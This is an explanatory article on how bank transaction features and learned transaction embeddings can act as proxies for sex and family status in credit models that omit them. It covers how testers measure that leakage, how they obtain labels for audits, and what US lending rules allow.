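# How bank transaction data reveal sex and family status to credit models that leave them out

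## Why deleting sex and family status does not remove them

Credit scoring uses the records of past borrowers to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. Many countries bar lenders from using an applicant's sex in that estimate. Some also bar parts of family status, meaning whether someone is married, has children, is pregnant, is a lone parent or cares for a relative. Lenders usually comply by deleting the field before they build the model. But if the remaining columns record what applicants buy and which benefits they receive, they still contain much of the deleted information, and a model can pick it up without anyone intending it. Testers have to measure how much information remains, whether a given model uses it and whether applicants lose by it, and the answers vary a good deal from one lender's data to another's.

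### What a credit model does

A lender starts with data on loans it has already made. For each loan, it has the information it held when the borrower applied, such as income, loan size and earlier repayments, and a record of whether the borrower later defaulted. A statistical procedure finds the weights on the application data that best reproduce the recorded defaults. The lender applies these weights to a new applicant's data to get a probability of default, say 4%. If it lends only to applicants below a cut-off of 5%, it approves this applicant but would reject one at 6%. The cut-off is a commercial choice. The teaching text *Logistic credit scoring* contrasts a bank that approves 80% of applications with one that approves 65% and so takes on fewer defaults.

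A credit model gives weight to any feature that was associated with default in past loans, whatever the reason for the association.

Lenders leave sex out of credit models mainly because the law requires it. In the United States, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), scoring models may not use race, ethnicity, national origin or sex, and may use age only to a limited extent. Outside mortgage lending, creditors generally may not even collect most of these facts. The Board saw a benefit in this, because loan officers differed in how they judged applicants, and a formula without personal characteristics is at least consistent. A model built without the protected attribute (a characteristic the law protects) is called a blind model, and researchers call the approach fairness through unawareness.

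Lenders can also defend a model simply by saying that it leaves out sex. When customers complained that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than men, its issuer, Goldman Sachs, replied that gender had not been an input, as Alex Kessler and Jacobo Menajovsky of the Center for Financial Inclusion recount. The reply could neither prove nor disprove the allegation, because a list of inputs does not show what the inputs reveal about gender. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) rates unawareness, the practice of leaving out such attributes, as generally insufficient for this reason. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) had already warned that when firms base decisions on months or years of someone's online activity, membership of a group may be "embedded holographically in the history". A current account is much closer to that kind of history than the credit records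 in the Board's report, which mostly list debts and repayments.

### One month in a bank account

Transaction data are the dated list of payments into and out of an account, with amounts and descriptions. Open banking is the set of rules and systems that lets a customer share that list with another firm, such as a lender. Lenders want it partly because an applicant needs a credit history to get a loan and a loan to get a credit history, a problem that *AI Opacity in the Financial Industry and How to Break It*, by Bednarz and Przhedetsky, describes. Transaction data let lenders assess applicants who have no credit history, but also give lenders more grounds for refusing a loan. The paper reports that Australian consumers have claimed they were refused loans because of takeaway orders and digital subscriptions.

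Sharing bank data is now routine in Britain. Open Banking Limited, the body behind the UK system, counted 18.81 million user connections in June 2026. The number of people is smaller because, as Joachim explains in *Open banking in 2025*, connections are counted per bank brand, so a customer of two banks appears twice. It is also unclear from this count how many users were applying for credit, although Joachim lists lending and affordability checks among the uses. In the United States, PYMNTS's *Equifax Equips Lenders With Mastercard Open Finance Insights* (2026) reported in October that the credit-reporting agency Equifax now offers lenders the ordinary credit file together with financial data that customers have agreed to share.

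Here is an invented month from an invented British applicant's account, cut down to a dozen lines.

| Day | Entry | Amount | What it might hint at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Salary, Northfield Council | +£1,840 | Little |
| 2 | D Hughes, "half rent" | +£425 | A partner, or a flatmate |
| 2 | Marsh Lettings | −£850 | Little |
| 5 | Child benefit | +£180 | A child, almost certainly; a woman, probably |
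| 6 | Little Acorns Nursery | −£310 | A child under school age |
| 9 | Supermarket | −£96 | Perhaps the size of the household |
| 12 | Hair salon | −£62 | A woman, weakly |
| 15 | School lunches | −£45 | A child at school |
| 18 | Betting site | −£10 | A man, weakly |
| 21 | Womenswear shop | −£48 | A woman, unless it was a present |
| 24 | Returned direct debit | £0 | Nothing obvious about sex or family |
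| 27 | Overdraft charge | −£6 | Nothing obvious about sex or family |

A child benefit payment is a direct marker of family status, since an applicant who receives it is almost certainly responsible for a child. It is also a clue to sex, because women receive it more often than men. Among the UK applicants studied in *The double-edged sword of Big Data and AI for the disadvantaged* (Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos, 2025), the correlation between receiving child benefit and being female was 0.36. A lender can easily delete direct markers by searching for terms such as "child benefit" and dropping every match.

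Payments to a salon, a womenswear shop or a betting site are harder to deal with. Each is a proxy, a permitted feature that carries some information about a protected attribute. Each is weak evidence on its own, because men also go to salons and women also gamble. In the same UK data, the correlation between gambling spend and being female was only −0.12. Several proxies together can be much stronger evidence. Suppose five features each occur one and a half times as often among women as among men, in a population split evenly between the two. Seeing one of them raises the probability that the applicant is a woman from 50% to 60%. If the five are independent of each other within each sex, seeing all of them gives odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. Real spending habits overlap, so the gain is smaller in practice. Still, the course text *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*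 concludes that removing every possible proxy is usually not viable, partly because nobody can foresee which combinations will reveal a protected attribute.

Testers therefore usually train a separate model, called an attribute predictor, to guess the protected attribute from the features the credit model is allowed to use, instead of judging the list by eye. The predictor is used only to measure how much information about the deleted attribute remains in those features, not to decide loans.

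### How a useless feature earns weight

A proxy can enter a credit model even when it has no bearing on repayment. Suppose a lender's past borrowers include equal numbers of women and men, and that 4% of the women and 6% of the men defaulted. Suppose 60% of the women and 20% of the men shop regularly at one chain, and that within each sex, shoppers and non-shoppers default at the same rate. A lender who knew each borrower's sex would learn nothing more about default risk from the shopping.

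The lender has deleted the sex field, though. Out of every 100 women and 100 men, 60 women and 20 men are shoppers, so three quarters of the shoppers are women. Since women default at 4% and men at 6%, the shoppers' default rate is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 6% = 4.5%. The 40 women and 80 men who do not shop there have a default rate of about 5.3%, so a model trained on these loans will score shoppers as safer. If the lender restored the sex field, the weight on shopping would fall to zero, because shopping predicts default only through its correlation with sex.

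According to the Federal Reserve Board, a feature can work in this way only if the personal characteristic is correlated with both the feature and repayment. If the women and men in the example had both defaulted at a rate of 5%, the shoppers and non-shoppers would have too. The model would then have given shopping no weight, however many of the shoppers were women.

A credit model can use transaction data as a stand-in for sex or family status without anyone intending to discriminate. In the United States, according to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), the term "proxy discrimination" historically referred to people who chose a stand-in because of its link to a protected group. The term now also covers cases where a model selects the stand-in during training.

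### Measuring how well something predicts

Testers usually report how well a model predicts an attribute, such as sex, as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other.

A predictor's AUC is the share of woman-man pairs in which it gives the woman the higher score, with ties counting as half. For example, suppose a predictor of how likely each person is to be a woman gives three women, Amira, Beth and Dina, scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two men, Carl and Ed, scores of 0.6 and 0.2. These five people form six woman-man pairs, and the predictor ranks all of them correctly except Dina and Carl, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and ranking every woman above every man would give 1. The chain-store habit in the example above, a single yes-or-no feature, has an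 AUC of 0.70, because only the woman shops there in 48% of pairs and the two are tied in another 44%.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores and involves no cut-off, so it is not the percentage of people whom the predictor classifies correctly. It is also unstable in small samples. If Dina and Carl had swapped places, the AUC would have risen from 0.83 to 1.

Published values for sex vary widely with the data. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) got at most 0.65 on Taiwanese credit card records, while Kim and colleagues' best models reached about 0.9 on UK bank transactions.

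### Prediction, reliance and harm

An AUC of 0.9 for sex shows that someone can predict sex well from the features. People often confuse this with two other questions: whether the credit model relies on that information when it scores applicants, and whether anyone is worse off as a result. The AUC answers neither, so it doesn't prove that the lender discriminates.

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, uses three concepts to sort the competing definitions of the term. Capacity is a feature's ability to recreate the protected attribute, proxy use is the feature's actual influence on the score, and bottom-line impact is an association between the decisions and the protected attribute. He notes that capacity is a matter of degree and so common that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and accuse almost any feature of being a proxy.

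Whether data can predict race, whether a lender uses a proxy for race, and whether its decisions are associated with race are separate questions. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an imaginary bank whose applicants' zip codes indicate their race. In one version, the bank lends in a group of zip codes that includes both a mostly white area and a mostly black one. This grouping has nothing to do with race, but a tester who looked only at prediction would wrongly accuse the bank because it could have inferred race from the data. In another version, the bank favours the white areas and hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and would probably decline. Its offers then show no association with race, so a tester who looked only at approval rates would miss the bank's use of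 a proxy. Datta and colleagues add that almost any protected class is likely to be predictable from enough input features, so a rule against predictability alone would outlaw most machine-learned models.

A gap in approvals can also have little to do with the proxy a tester has found. A model might give the womenswear shop a small weight while income accounts for nearly all of the difference between men's and women's approval rates, so dropping the shop would barely change that difference.

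Harm is probably the hardest of the three to pin down, because it needs a comparison. If the cut-off in the chain-store example is a 5% default rate, the blind model accepts shoppers, at 4.5%, and refuses everyone else, at 5.3%. It approves 60% of the women and 20% of the men, so the acceptance gap, the difference in approval rates, is 40 percentage points in women's favour. Yet the other 40% of women, whose actual default rate is 4%, lose loans that a model with the sex column would have given them. That model would also have refused every man. Which group the blind model hurts depends on whether harm is judged by equal approval or accurate scoring. The same conflict occurs in real lending. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a US fintech lender, estimates that adding race and gender to the risk model would raise women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points and lower men's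 by 0.5, but notes that US law would not permit such a model.

It makes sense to start with prediction, then test reliance and only then look for harm. If the features taken together contain no trace of sex, no score computed from them can rely on it, and approval rates cannot differ between men and women except by chance. The only complaint left for the lender to answer would be about accuracy. Few lenders using transaction data are likely to be in that position, so the first step is to find out how much the features reveal about sex. That begins with how a lender turns a list of payments into features.

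## Turning bank transactions into behavioural features

The usual credit scoring methods need the same columns for every applicant, but one applicant's account may hold 300 transactions and another's 3,000. Lenders therefore compute behavioural features, numbers that summarise how someone runs an account, such as monthly spending on gambling or the regularity of purchases. Small decisions, such as which words mark a payment as gambling or which payments count as pay, affect how much these features reveal about sex and family status.

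### From raw entries to monthly averages

Kim and colleagues had six fields for each transaction in their UK data: the amount, date, description, classification, category and remaining balance. They kept only applicants with at least six months of complete records and at least ten transactions a month, because an average over only a few transactions is unreliable.

The first step in building features is to use a copy of the transaction data from the right date. Banks amend entries as payments go from pending to approved or reversed, so today's copy of last year's transactions may contain facts that nobody knew last year. Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in *Your Spending Needs Attention*, describe a case at the digital bank Nubank in which buy-now-pay-later prepayments had changed transaction timestamps and leaked future information into the data. Nubank now gives its models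 each transaction as it stood on the day of scoring.

Descriptions need more work, because many are abbreviations that mean nothing outside the bank. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito, 2026) describes a system at a large Japanese bank that matches each garbled payee name to a registered company, then searches the web for what the company does. The system drops any name that fits several companies, and the remaining payees covered 82.6% of transactions. It also records the direction of each payment. Someone who pays a music school is probably a parent or a pupil, while someone the school pays is probably a teacher.

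The next step is to assign each payment to a category. An outside firm's algorithm had already sorted the payments in Kim and colleagues' data into 56 categories, including "groceries and housekeeping", "fashion and beauty" and "child and school". *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints* (2021), a study of personality, sorted the payments of 6,408 people into 285 categories and derived 578 features, including each category's share of a person's number of payments and total spending. Finer categories can make better proxies for sex, because a womenswear shop may get its own category instead of being grouped with men's shoes under "fashion and beauty".

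For gambling, Kim and colleagues searched the payment text themselves. They counted any outgoing payment as gambling if its text contained one of twenty terms, including "bet365", "paddy power", "lotto", "bingo", "casino", "mecca" and "monopoly". Applicants who spent an average of £100 or more a month on gambling were classed as gamblers, and they made up 20.2% of the total. A word list like this can count payments that aren't gambling. Mecca is a bingo chain, but the word also appears in the names of travel agents, and if the asterisk in the entry "bet*" stands for any ending, a payment to a friend called Beth would count too. The list also misses cash bets placed in betting shops. Bingo, lotteries and sports betting are all added into one total. If men and women favour different games, as seems likely, that total reveals less about sex than separate columns would.

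Measuring income also requires rules. Kim and colleagues counted wages, other money received, benefits, pensions and loans, but not refunds, returned direct debits or transfers between a person's own accounts. To separate salary from other income, they excluded payments whose text suggested a mobile transfer or gambling winnings, as well as amounts under £100 and multiples of £10, which are mostly small transfers from friends and relatives. The invented month in the previous section shows how such rules can fail. Applied literally, the rules would exclude the £1,840 salary because it is a multiple of ten, though real take-home pay seldom is. They would also count the £425 from D Hughes as salary unless its text suggested a transfer. Since Kim and colleagues count each distinct payer as a separate source of salary, the "number of salary sources" could partly record who shares the rent with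 a partner.

The final step is to add up each type of payment and divide by the number of months. Some features combine several totals. Disposable income, in Kim and colleagues' definition, is income other than loans, minus fixed spending, minus groceries. For the invented applicant:

- Income is £1,840 + £425 + £180 = £2,445.
- Fixed spending is £850 rent, £310 nursery, £45 school lunches and a £6 overdraft charge, or £1,211.
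- Groceries are £96, which leaves £1,138.

Without a child, the same applicant would not receive child benefit or pay for nursery or school lunches, and would have £1,313 left. Having a child changes this figure by £175, even though the column's name doesn't refer to children.

### Three measures of routine

Monthly averages omit the timing of payments. Two people who each spend £400 a month on groceries have the same average, even if one shops every Saturday and the other spends most of it on payday. Kim and colleagues therefore added three measures of routine.

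Persistence measures whether someone spreads spending over the month in the same way each time. The calculation splits each month into halves and takes the share of spending in each. If 80% of January's spending fell in the first half, January becomes (0.8, 0.2), and February might be (0.7, 0.3). The cosine similarity of the two pairs is the sum of their products divided by the product of their lengths:

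(0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (√(0.8² + 0.2²) × √(0.7² + 0.3²)) = 0.62 ÷ 0.628 ≈ 0.99

Persistence is the average of this figure over neighbouring months. It is 1 if the split never changes and 0 if all the spending moves from one half to the other every month. A weekly version uses seven shares, one for each day.

The two-part version is rather insensitive to changes in timing. Moving a tenth of the spending from one half of the month to the other barely lowers the score, and a complete reversal, from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8), still gives 0.47. It also ignores amounts, so someone who spends £100 one month and £1,000 the next scores 1 if the split is the same. Kim and colleagues also compute persistence for single categories. A parent who pays the nursery on the 6th of every month has a persistence of 1 in "child and school". For someone who never spends in that category, the formula divides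 zero by zero, so the lender has to fill in a value. Unless that value coincides with ordinary scores, it identifies the people who have no such spending.

Burstiness measures whether purchases come at even intervals or in clusters. It uses the gaps between one purchase and the next. If r is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, then

B = (r − 1) ÷ (r + 1)

The burstiness measure B is (r − 1) ÷ (r + 1), where r is the standard deviation of the gaps between purchases divided by their mean. Someone who buys something exactly every three days has gaps with a standard deviation of 0, so r = 0 and B = −1. Gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 26 days have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 10, so r is 1.67 and B is 0.67 ÷ 2.67, or 0.25. According to *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019), which credits the measure to Goh and Barabási, purely random timing gives 0, and B approaches 1 only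 in extremely bursty cases.

The scale works badly for short records, though. With five gaps, r cannot exceed 2, so B cannot exceed 0.33 however uneven the purchases are. The 0.25 in the example is close to that maximum. With fifty gaps, the maximum is 0.75. Burstiness therefore partly reflects how many purchases someone makes. *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences* (2016) gives a formula that removes this effect, but Kim and colleagues used the original one.

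Kim and colleagues' data add another distortion because they contain the date of each purchase but not the hour. Someone who makes exactly two purchases every day has gaps of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so B is 0, the value for random timing, even though the pattern is perfectly regular. B also doesn't depend on the order of the gaps. In *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*, rearranging the gaps in a random series made it look bursty or regular. The memory coefficient captures that order, but it is not among Kim and colleagues' features.

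Volatility measures how much a monthly figure, such as income or the average balance, moves around. If c is the standard deviation divided by the mean (the coefficient of variation), then

V = c ÷ √(1 + c²)

An income that alternates between £1,000 and £3,000 has a mean of £2,000 and a standard deviation of £1,000, so c is 0.5 and V is about 0.45. Dividing c by √(1 + c²) keeps V between 0 and 1, whereas c has no upper limit. Kim and colleagues chose V because c is sensitive to the mean and to outliers.

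The bound does not remove that sensitivity when the mean is close to zero, as it often is for bank balances. Monthly balances of £1,900, £2,020 and £2,110 give a volatility of 0.04. Balances of −£100, £20 and £110 rise and fall by the same amounts, but their mean is only £10, so their volatility is 0.99. High volatility in balances is therefore largely a sign of having little money. This matters in this population because Kim and colleagues sorted their applicants into five groups by financial behaviour, and the average balance was between about £50 and £105 in four of them.

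### Features that nobody designed

According to *Learning Transactions Representations for Information Management in Banks* (2024), credit scoring researchers have tended to prefer hand-made features with fairly traditional models because that combination usually beat neural networks. Some large financial firms now train a neural network on the transaction sequences of millions of accounts. The network converts each account into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, which a credit model can use instead of hand-made features or alongside them.

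In *Open Banking Foundational Model*, Polleti, Santana and Fontes (2025) of the payments company Trustly wrote each transaction as a short "sentence" giving its direction, its amount to the nearest band (of $50, for instance) and its description, so that an account's history became a document. They collected up to 90 days of history from ten million accounts in the United States and Canada, hid some of the words at random and trained a network to predict them from the rest, adjusting its weights slightly after each wrong prediction. No one has to label the data, because the hidden word is the right answer. After training, the network's output at one special position serves as the vector for the whole account.

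Revolut, a British financial technology firm, did this on a much larger scale, using 24 billion events from 26 million users (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026, *PRAGMA*). The events included movements around the app and messages from the company as well as payments. Revolut hid single items, entire events and all the values of a chosen field, such as every amount. The network also receives the hour, day of the week and day of the month of each event, which gives it far more detail about timing than the three formulas above. To predict default within 12 months, Revolut either fits a simple model to the finished vector or retrains a small part of the network. The AUC of the largest version was 12.4% higher than that of the firm's existing specialised model, though Revolut publishes only relative figures.

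Nubank's network learns by predicting what comes next, as chatbots do, instead of filling in blanks. Each transaction takes up about 14 tokens (the units the network processes) for its sign, amount band, date and description, so a window of 2,048 tokens holds roughly 146 transactions. Braithwaite and colleagues then trained the network further to predict missed payments, together with 291 ordinary features such as credit bureau scores. This raised the AUC by a relative 1.25%, and the model is now used in credit decisions for more than 100 million people. The bank could also remove 90% of its hand-made transaction features with no loss of accuracy. In a smaller test, however, a model with only the 291 features did better than one with only the raw transactions, and a model with both did best.

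Another method, contrastive training, takes random slices of many customers' histories and trains the network to give similar vectors to slices from the same customer and different vectors to slices from different customers.

None of these training tasks refers to sex or children, but encoding both helps the network do better at all of them. If the hidden entry in the invented month is "school lunches", the network can guess it much more easily once it has inferred from the child benefit and nursery fees that the family has a child. Contrastive training probably favours traits such as sex, which stay the same for one person and differ between people. Polleti and colleagues predicted gender better from their vectors than from hand-made features, but they published only scores rescaled so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which hides how large the difference was.

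Vectors also make the proxies harder to see. A lender can delete a column called "child and school" or explain it to a regulator. A vector might have 192 numbers, as in Revolut's smallest model, or 1,024, as in Nubank's larger one, and no single number need have a particular meaning. Family status can be spread across all of them, so deleting one changes little. Deleting the child benefit entries before they reach the network may not help much either, since a network trained to fill in missing entries is well suited to inferring them. Removing an attribute from a finished vector is also difficult. He, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that after a standard method had erased an attribute from image vectors overall, it could still be detected among images with the same label. A tester can still train a model to predict an attribute from the vectors, exactly as with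 named columns, but will have more trouble explaining the result.

Language models can also produce features that name family status explicitly. The Japanese system uses a language model to infer what kind of customer each payee suggests. For payments to one firm that offers housekeeping, babysitting and care for the elderly, the model's top result was a busy parent in a two-income family. It also fills in seven standard attributes, including "having children". The bank uses these profiles for marketing, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues left sexual orientation out of the system on ethical grounds. But a lender that bought or reused such profiles for credit scoring would put family status directly back into its model.

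### Direct markers, near markers and general behaviour

A lender that wants to limit what its features reveal can sort them by how clearly they indicate the protected attribute. Direct markers, such as the child benefit payment in the invented month, reveal it almost explicitly. In the UK data, carer and disability benefit payments are nearly as clear.

Deleting a direct marker usually leaves the information in the totals. Kim and colleagues' feature list includes child benefits, total benefits and total income, so a lender that removes only the child benefits column still has the same money in the other two. Removing it from the totals as well would understate the applicant's income. The invented applicant would drop from £2,445 a month to £2,265 and look less able to afford the loan. The loss can be much larger. In one of the five groups, made up almost entirely of women, benefits averaged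 £677 out of a monthly income of £3,008. Kim and colleagues ask whether lenders that ignore benefits when they assess affordability would put women with children at a disadvantage. A reasonable compromise is to count the money in total income without a separate column for its source, though the total would still contain some of the information.

Near markers are purchases that few people make without a child, such as nursery fees, school lunches and children's clothes. Payments to maternity clinics and wedding venues also count. Near markers are less certain signs than benefits, since grandparents also buy children's clothes, and nobody has a complete list because new shops open and transaction descriptions change. A lender can delete them, merge them into a broader category or keep them.

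Nursery fees are harder to leave out because they are a real and regular cost, and a lender that ignored them could approve a loan that a parent cannot repay. One solution is to separate two calculations that lenders often combine. The fees can count in the check on whether the applicant has enough money left each month, where their amount matters. They can stay out of the model that predicts default from past borrowers' behaviour, where "child and school" might get a weight simply because parents as a group defaulted more or less often. There is less reason to give children's clothes shops their own column, and merging them with other clothes shops loses little.

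General behaviour covers everything else, including groceries, gambling, the number of transactions, persistence, burstiness and volatility. These features provide much of the data's value to a lender, so deleting them all would defeat the purpose of asking for it. The lender needs to judge each feature separately, weighing how much it improves the prediction of default against how much it reveals about sex and family status. Gambling has an obvious connection with financial trouble, and a lender may want to keep it even though men gamble more. The case is weaker for burstiness, which is partly a count of purchases, and for persistence in a category that most men in the data may never use. Sometimes a lender can repair a feature instead of dropping it, for example by using the corrected burstiness formula or by measuring the volatility of a balance in pounds.

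Learned vectors mix all three kinds of information, so a lender can sort the transactions that go into the network but not the numbers that come out. Even sorting named columns depends on someone's judgement of what a payment suggests, which is least reliable for general behaviour. Few people could guess from the names alone whether grocery spending or salary volatility reveals more about an applicant's sex. To find out, a tester needs applicants whose sex and family status are known.

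## Obtaining the sex and family labels that a test needs

A label is an applicant's known sex or family status, and an attribute predictor learns from such labels. A lender that never records sex has no labels for it, so it cannot tell whether its features reveal sex or compare the approval rates of women and men.

The problem also arises outside lending. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR*, give the example of an AI system at the Dutch education agency that used age, education and distance, which can act as proxies for ethnicity. Their test is to try to predict ethnicity from combinations of the three, which requires a group of people whose ethnicity is on record.

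### Where labels come from

Identity checks probably give the most accurate labels for sex, since a scanned passport shows the applicant's sex. But many lenders check identity electronically without seeing a document, or check it only after provisionally approving someone. If only successful applicants have labels, a tester can use them to train a predictor of sex but cannot calculate the gap in acceptance rates between men and women. British money-laundering rules also limit what lenders may do with data from these checks, unless another law allows the use or the customer consents.

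It is cheaper to infer sex from first names, which lenders have for everyone. Polleti and colleagues labelled account holders as male or female by looking up their first names in the US Social Security Administration's records of baby names, and kept only names that the records tied clearly to one sex. This makes the remaining labels more accurate, but leaves out people with names like Taylor or Jordan. It can also mislabel people born abroad, since Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's in Italy. The sex associated with a name can also change over time, so a tester should use records for people born around the same time as the applicant. Payment text often includes the account holder's own name, for example on transfers between their accounts. A tester has to remove these names first, or the predictor may use the same name that determined the label.

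Benefit payments can serve as labels for family status, as child benefit did for Kim and colleagues. The tester needs no extra data, because the payments are already in the transaction records. The tester must then remove the payments from every feature, including totals, for the same reason as with names.

A voluntary survey is the only one of these sources that lets the tester ask exactly what they want to know, including whether someone is married or raising a child alone. But people choose whether to answer, and someone who has just been refused a loan has little reason to help the lender, so it helps to ask before the decision. The tester can check whether refused applicants replied less often, because the lender knows its decision on everyone. If it approved 80% of those who replied and 55% of those who did not, the survey provides little information about refused applicants.

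In some places, lenders can match customers to public data such as North Carolina's voter registers, which contain names, sex and self-reported race. Matching on names and addresses sometimes picks the wrong person, and it misses people who are not registered or have moved. In Britain, a 2023 government report promoted data intermediaries, trusted third parties that hold demographic data and run the test without showing the lender anyone's label.

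A sensible way to label sex is to infer it from names for the whole file, then use a smaller survey or a sample of identity documents to find out how often the inferred labels are wrong.

### Why family status is harder

Sex is one fact that seldom changes. Family status covers several facts, and a bank account records them unevenly.

Only one parent receives child benefit for a given child in the UK, usually the mother. A tester who uses the payment as the label for having children will therefore count most fathers who live with a partner as childless, even if they pay for school lunches every month. The predictor then learns partly to recognise mothers, so a high AUC for "has children" may partly reflect how well it predicts sex. Some parents never receive the payment, because high earners can opt out rather than repay the money through a tax charge, and some migrants aren't eligible.

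Joint accounts cause a different error. They record two people's spending under the name of whichever one applied, so a man may be labelled correctly while the features drawn from his account also reflect his wife's purchases. A tester can set joint accounts aside and report on them separately, though they are also some of the best evidence that someone has a partner.

No regular transaction directly shows that a couple without children is married. A payment to a wedding venue happens once and may fall outside the data, and shared rent, like the payment from D Hughes in the invented month, doesn't prove that two people are married. A tester who needs marriage labels will usually have to ask customers.

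Family status also changes. An applicant may have had a baby in the fourth month of a six-month transaction history, or may have separated by the time a survey arrives half a year later. The label should describe the applicant's family status on the day of the application, since that is when the lender made its decision. Its name should also match what it measures. "Receives child benefit" is a better column name than "parent", because readers won't mistake the recipients for all parents.

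### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants with children and 1,000 without. It approves 60% of the parents and 70% of the others, a true acceptance gap of 10 percentage points. The table shows what a tester would measure if 200 of the 2,000 labels (10%) were wrong in each of three ways.

| People with the wrong label | Approved among "parents" | Approved among "childless" | Measured gap against parents |
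|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 10 points |
| 100 from each group, at random | 610 of 1,000 (61%) | 690 of 1,000 (69%) | 8 points |
| 200 well-paid parents, 190 of them approved | 410 of 800 (51%) | 890 of 1,200 (74%) | 23 points |
| 200 poorly paid parents, 40 of them approved | 560 of 800 (70%) | 740 of 1,200 (62%) | −8 points |

Random errors shrink the gap because each labelled group now contains some people from the other. If p is the share of labelled parents who really are parents, and q is the share of labelled childless people who really are childless, then

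measured gap = true gap × (p + q − 1)

Here p and q are both 0.9, which gives 10 × 0.8 = 8 points. Adding more applicants would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

The measured gap shrinks much more for small groups. Suppose lone parents are 100 of 2,000 applicants and the label is again wrong for a random 10% of each group. The people labelled as lone parents then include 90 who are and 190 who are not, so p is only 0.32, and a true gap of 10 points would be measured as about 3.

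The same factor applies to the part of an attribute predictor's AUC above 0.5. With two equal groups and 10% of the test labels wrong at random, a predictor with a true AUC of 0.90 would appear to have an AUC of 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.82. A modest AUC can therefore come from poor labels as well as uninformative features.

Label errors that depend on income are more dangerous because they can push the result either way. If well-paid parents opt out of child benefit, they are labelled childless, and because the lender approves most of them, the measured gap more than doubles. If the label misses poorly paid parents, perhaps because they cannot claim or because the benefit goes into an account they did not share, parents appear to do better than everyone else.

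A tester who has checked a sample of labels can estimate p and q and divide the measured gap by p + q − 1. This is a reasonable correction for random errors, but if income-related errors have already exaggerated the gap, it exaggerates the gap further. So it is worth checking whether the wrongly labelled people in the sample were approved about as often as the others in their true group.

### Evidence from inferred race

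The best recent evidence on inferred labels concerns race. US lenders mostly cannot ask for race outside mortgage lending, so regulators have inferred it, most prominently in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, studied the effects of inferring race using 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race on the register. They used Bayes' rule to combine each voter's first name, surname and area, then assigned the most probable race. This label was right for about 81% of voters.

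Xin and colleagues then gave each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for people of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. When they grouped voters by self-reported race, Black voters' premiums averaged $2.66 more than white voters'. To isolate the effect of mixing, they replaced each premium with the average for the voter's true group and sorted people by inferred race. The gap fell to $1.71, largely because the inference had labelled more than 82,000 white voters as Black.

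With the actual premiums, however, the gap by inferred race was $3.42, larger than the true gap, probably because the label and the premium both depend on where someone lives. A Black voter in a mostly white area is more likely to be labelled white and also has that area's premium. The errors were larger in ZIP codes whose racial make-up differed more from the state's, and they remained correlated with premiums after the researchers allowed for local income, poverty and unemployment. Some of the earlier lending studies they cite found exaggerated gaps, and others found shrunken ones.

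The exaggeration is probably a different size in lending, where decisions depend on much more than an address. The premiums in this study are averages for a standard driver and differ only by ZIP code, age and sex, so errors tied to location have an unusually strong effect.

Xin and colleagues point out that the arithmetic of mixing applies to any protected attribute, though they tested only race. Sex should be easier, because women and men live in the same neighbourhoods and in similar numbers, and first names indicate sex fairly well. Errors in name-based labels can still be related to income through age or country of birth. Family status looks more like race in this respect, and may be worse, since some of its groups are small and the most common label depends directly on income.

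### What US lenders may ask

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending in the United States, and Regulation B puts it into practice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender may not ask an applicant's sex, apart from some exceptions. Mortgage lenders have to ask, for monitoring. Any lender may offer a choice of titles such as Ms. or Mr. if the form makes clear that the choice is optional. And a lender may ask for the purpose of a self-test, meaning a study designed to check its own compliance with the Act. It must then tell applicants that:

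- they don't have to answer;
- the lender wants the information to monitor its compliance;
- federal law bars it from discriminating on the basis of the answer or of a refusal to answer;
- it will record certain information from appearance or surname if they don't answer, where that applies.

A US lender can often get a good label for children but no direct label for marriage. It may ask about the number and ages of an applicant's dependants, as long as it does so without regard to sex or marital status, but it may not ask about plans to have children. For an individual unsecured loan, it generally may not ask about marital status, and the self-test exception covers sex but not marital status.

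These rules restrict what a lender asks and don't mention inferring sex from names it already holds. Labels inferred this way are the cheapest, but a lender that tests with them may have to hand over the results, which gives it a reason not to test. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* lets a lender keep the results of a self-test from regulators and from applicants who sue under the Act, but only if the test creates information that the lender could not get from its loan files. A survey of applicants can qualify, but a statistical analysis of existing files does not, and labelling those files by first name probably counts as such an analysis. To keep the protection, the lender must also correct any likely violation it finds, and it must not publish the results or use them in its defence.

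The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that took effect in July, did not change the limits on what lenders may ask. It did remove the effects test, under which a neutral policy could count as discrimination because of its results. Because a self-test has to measure compliance with the Act, a survey meant only to compare approval rates may now be harder to defend as a self-test. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the rule is being challenged in court.

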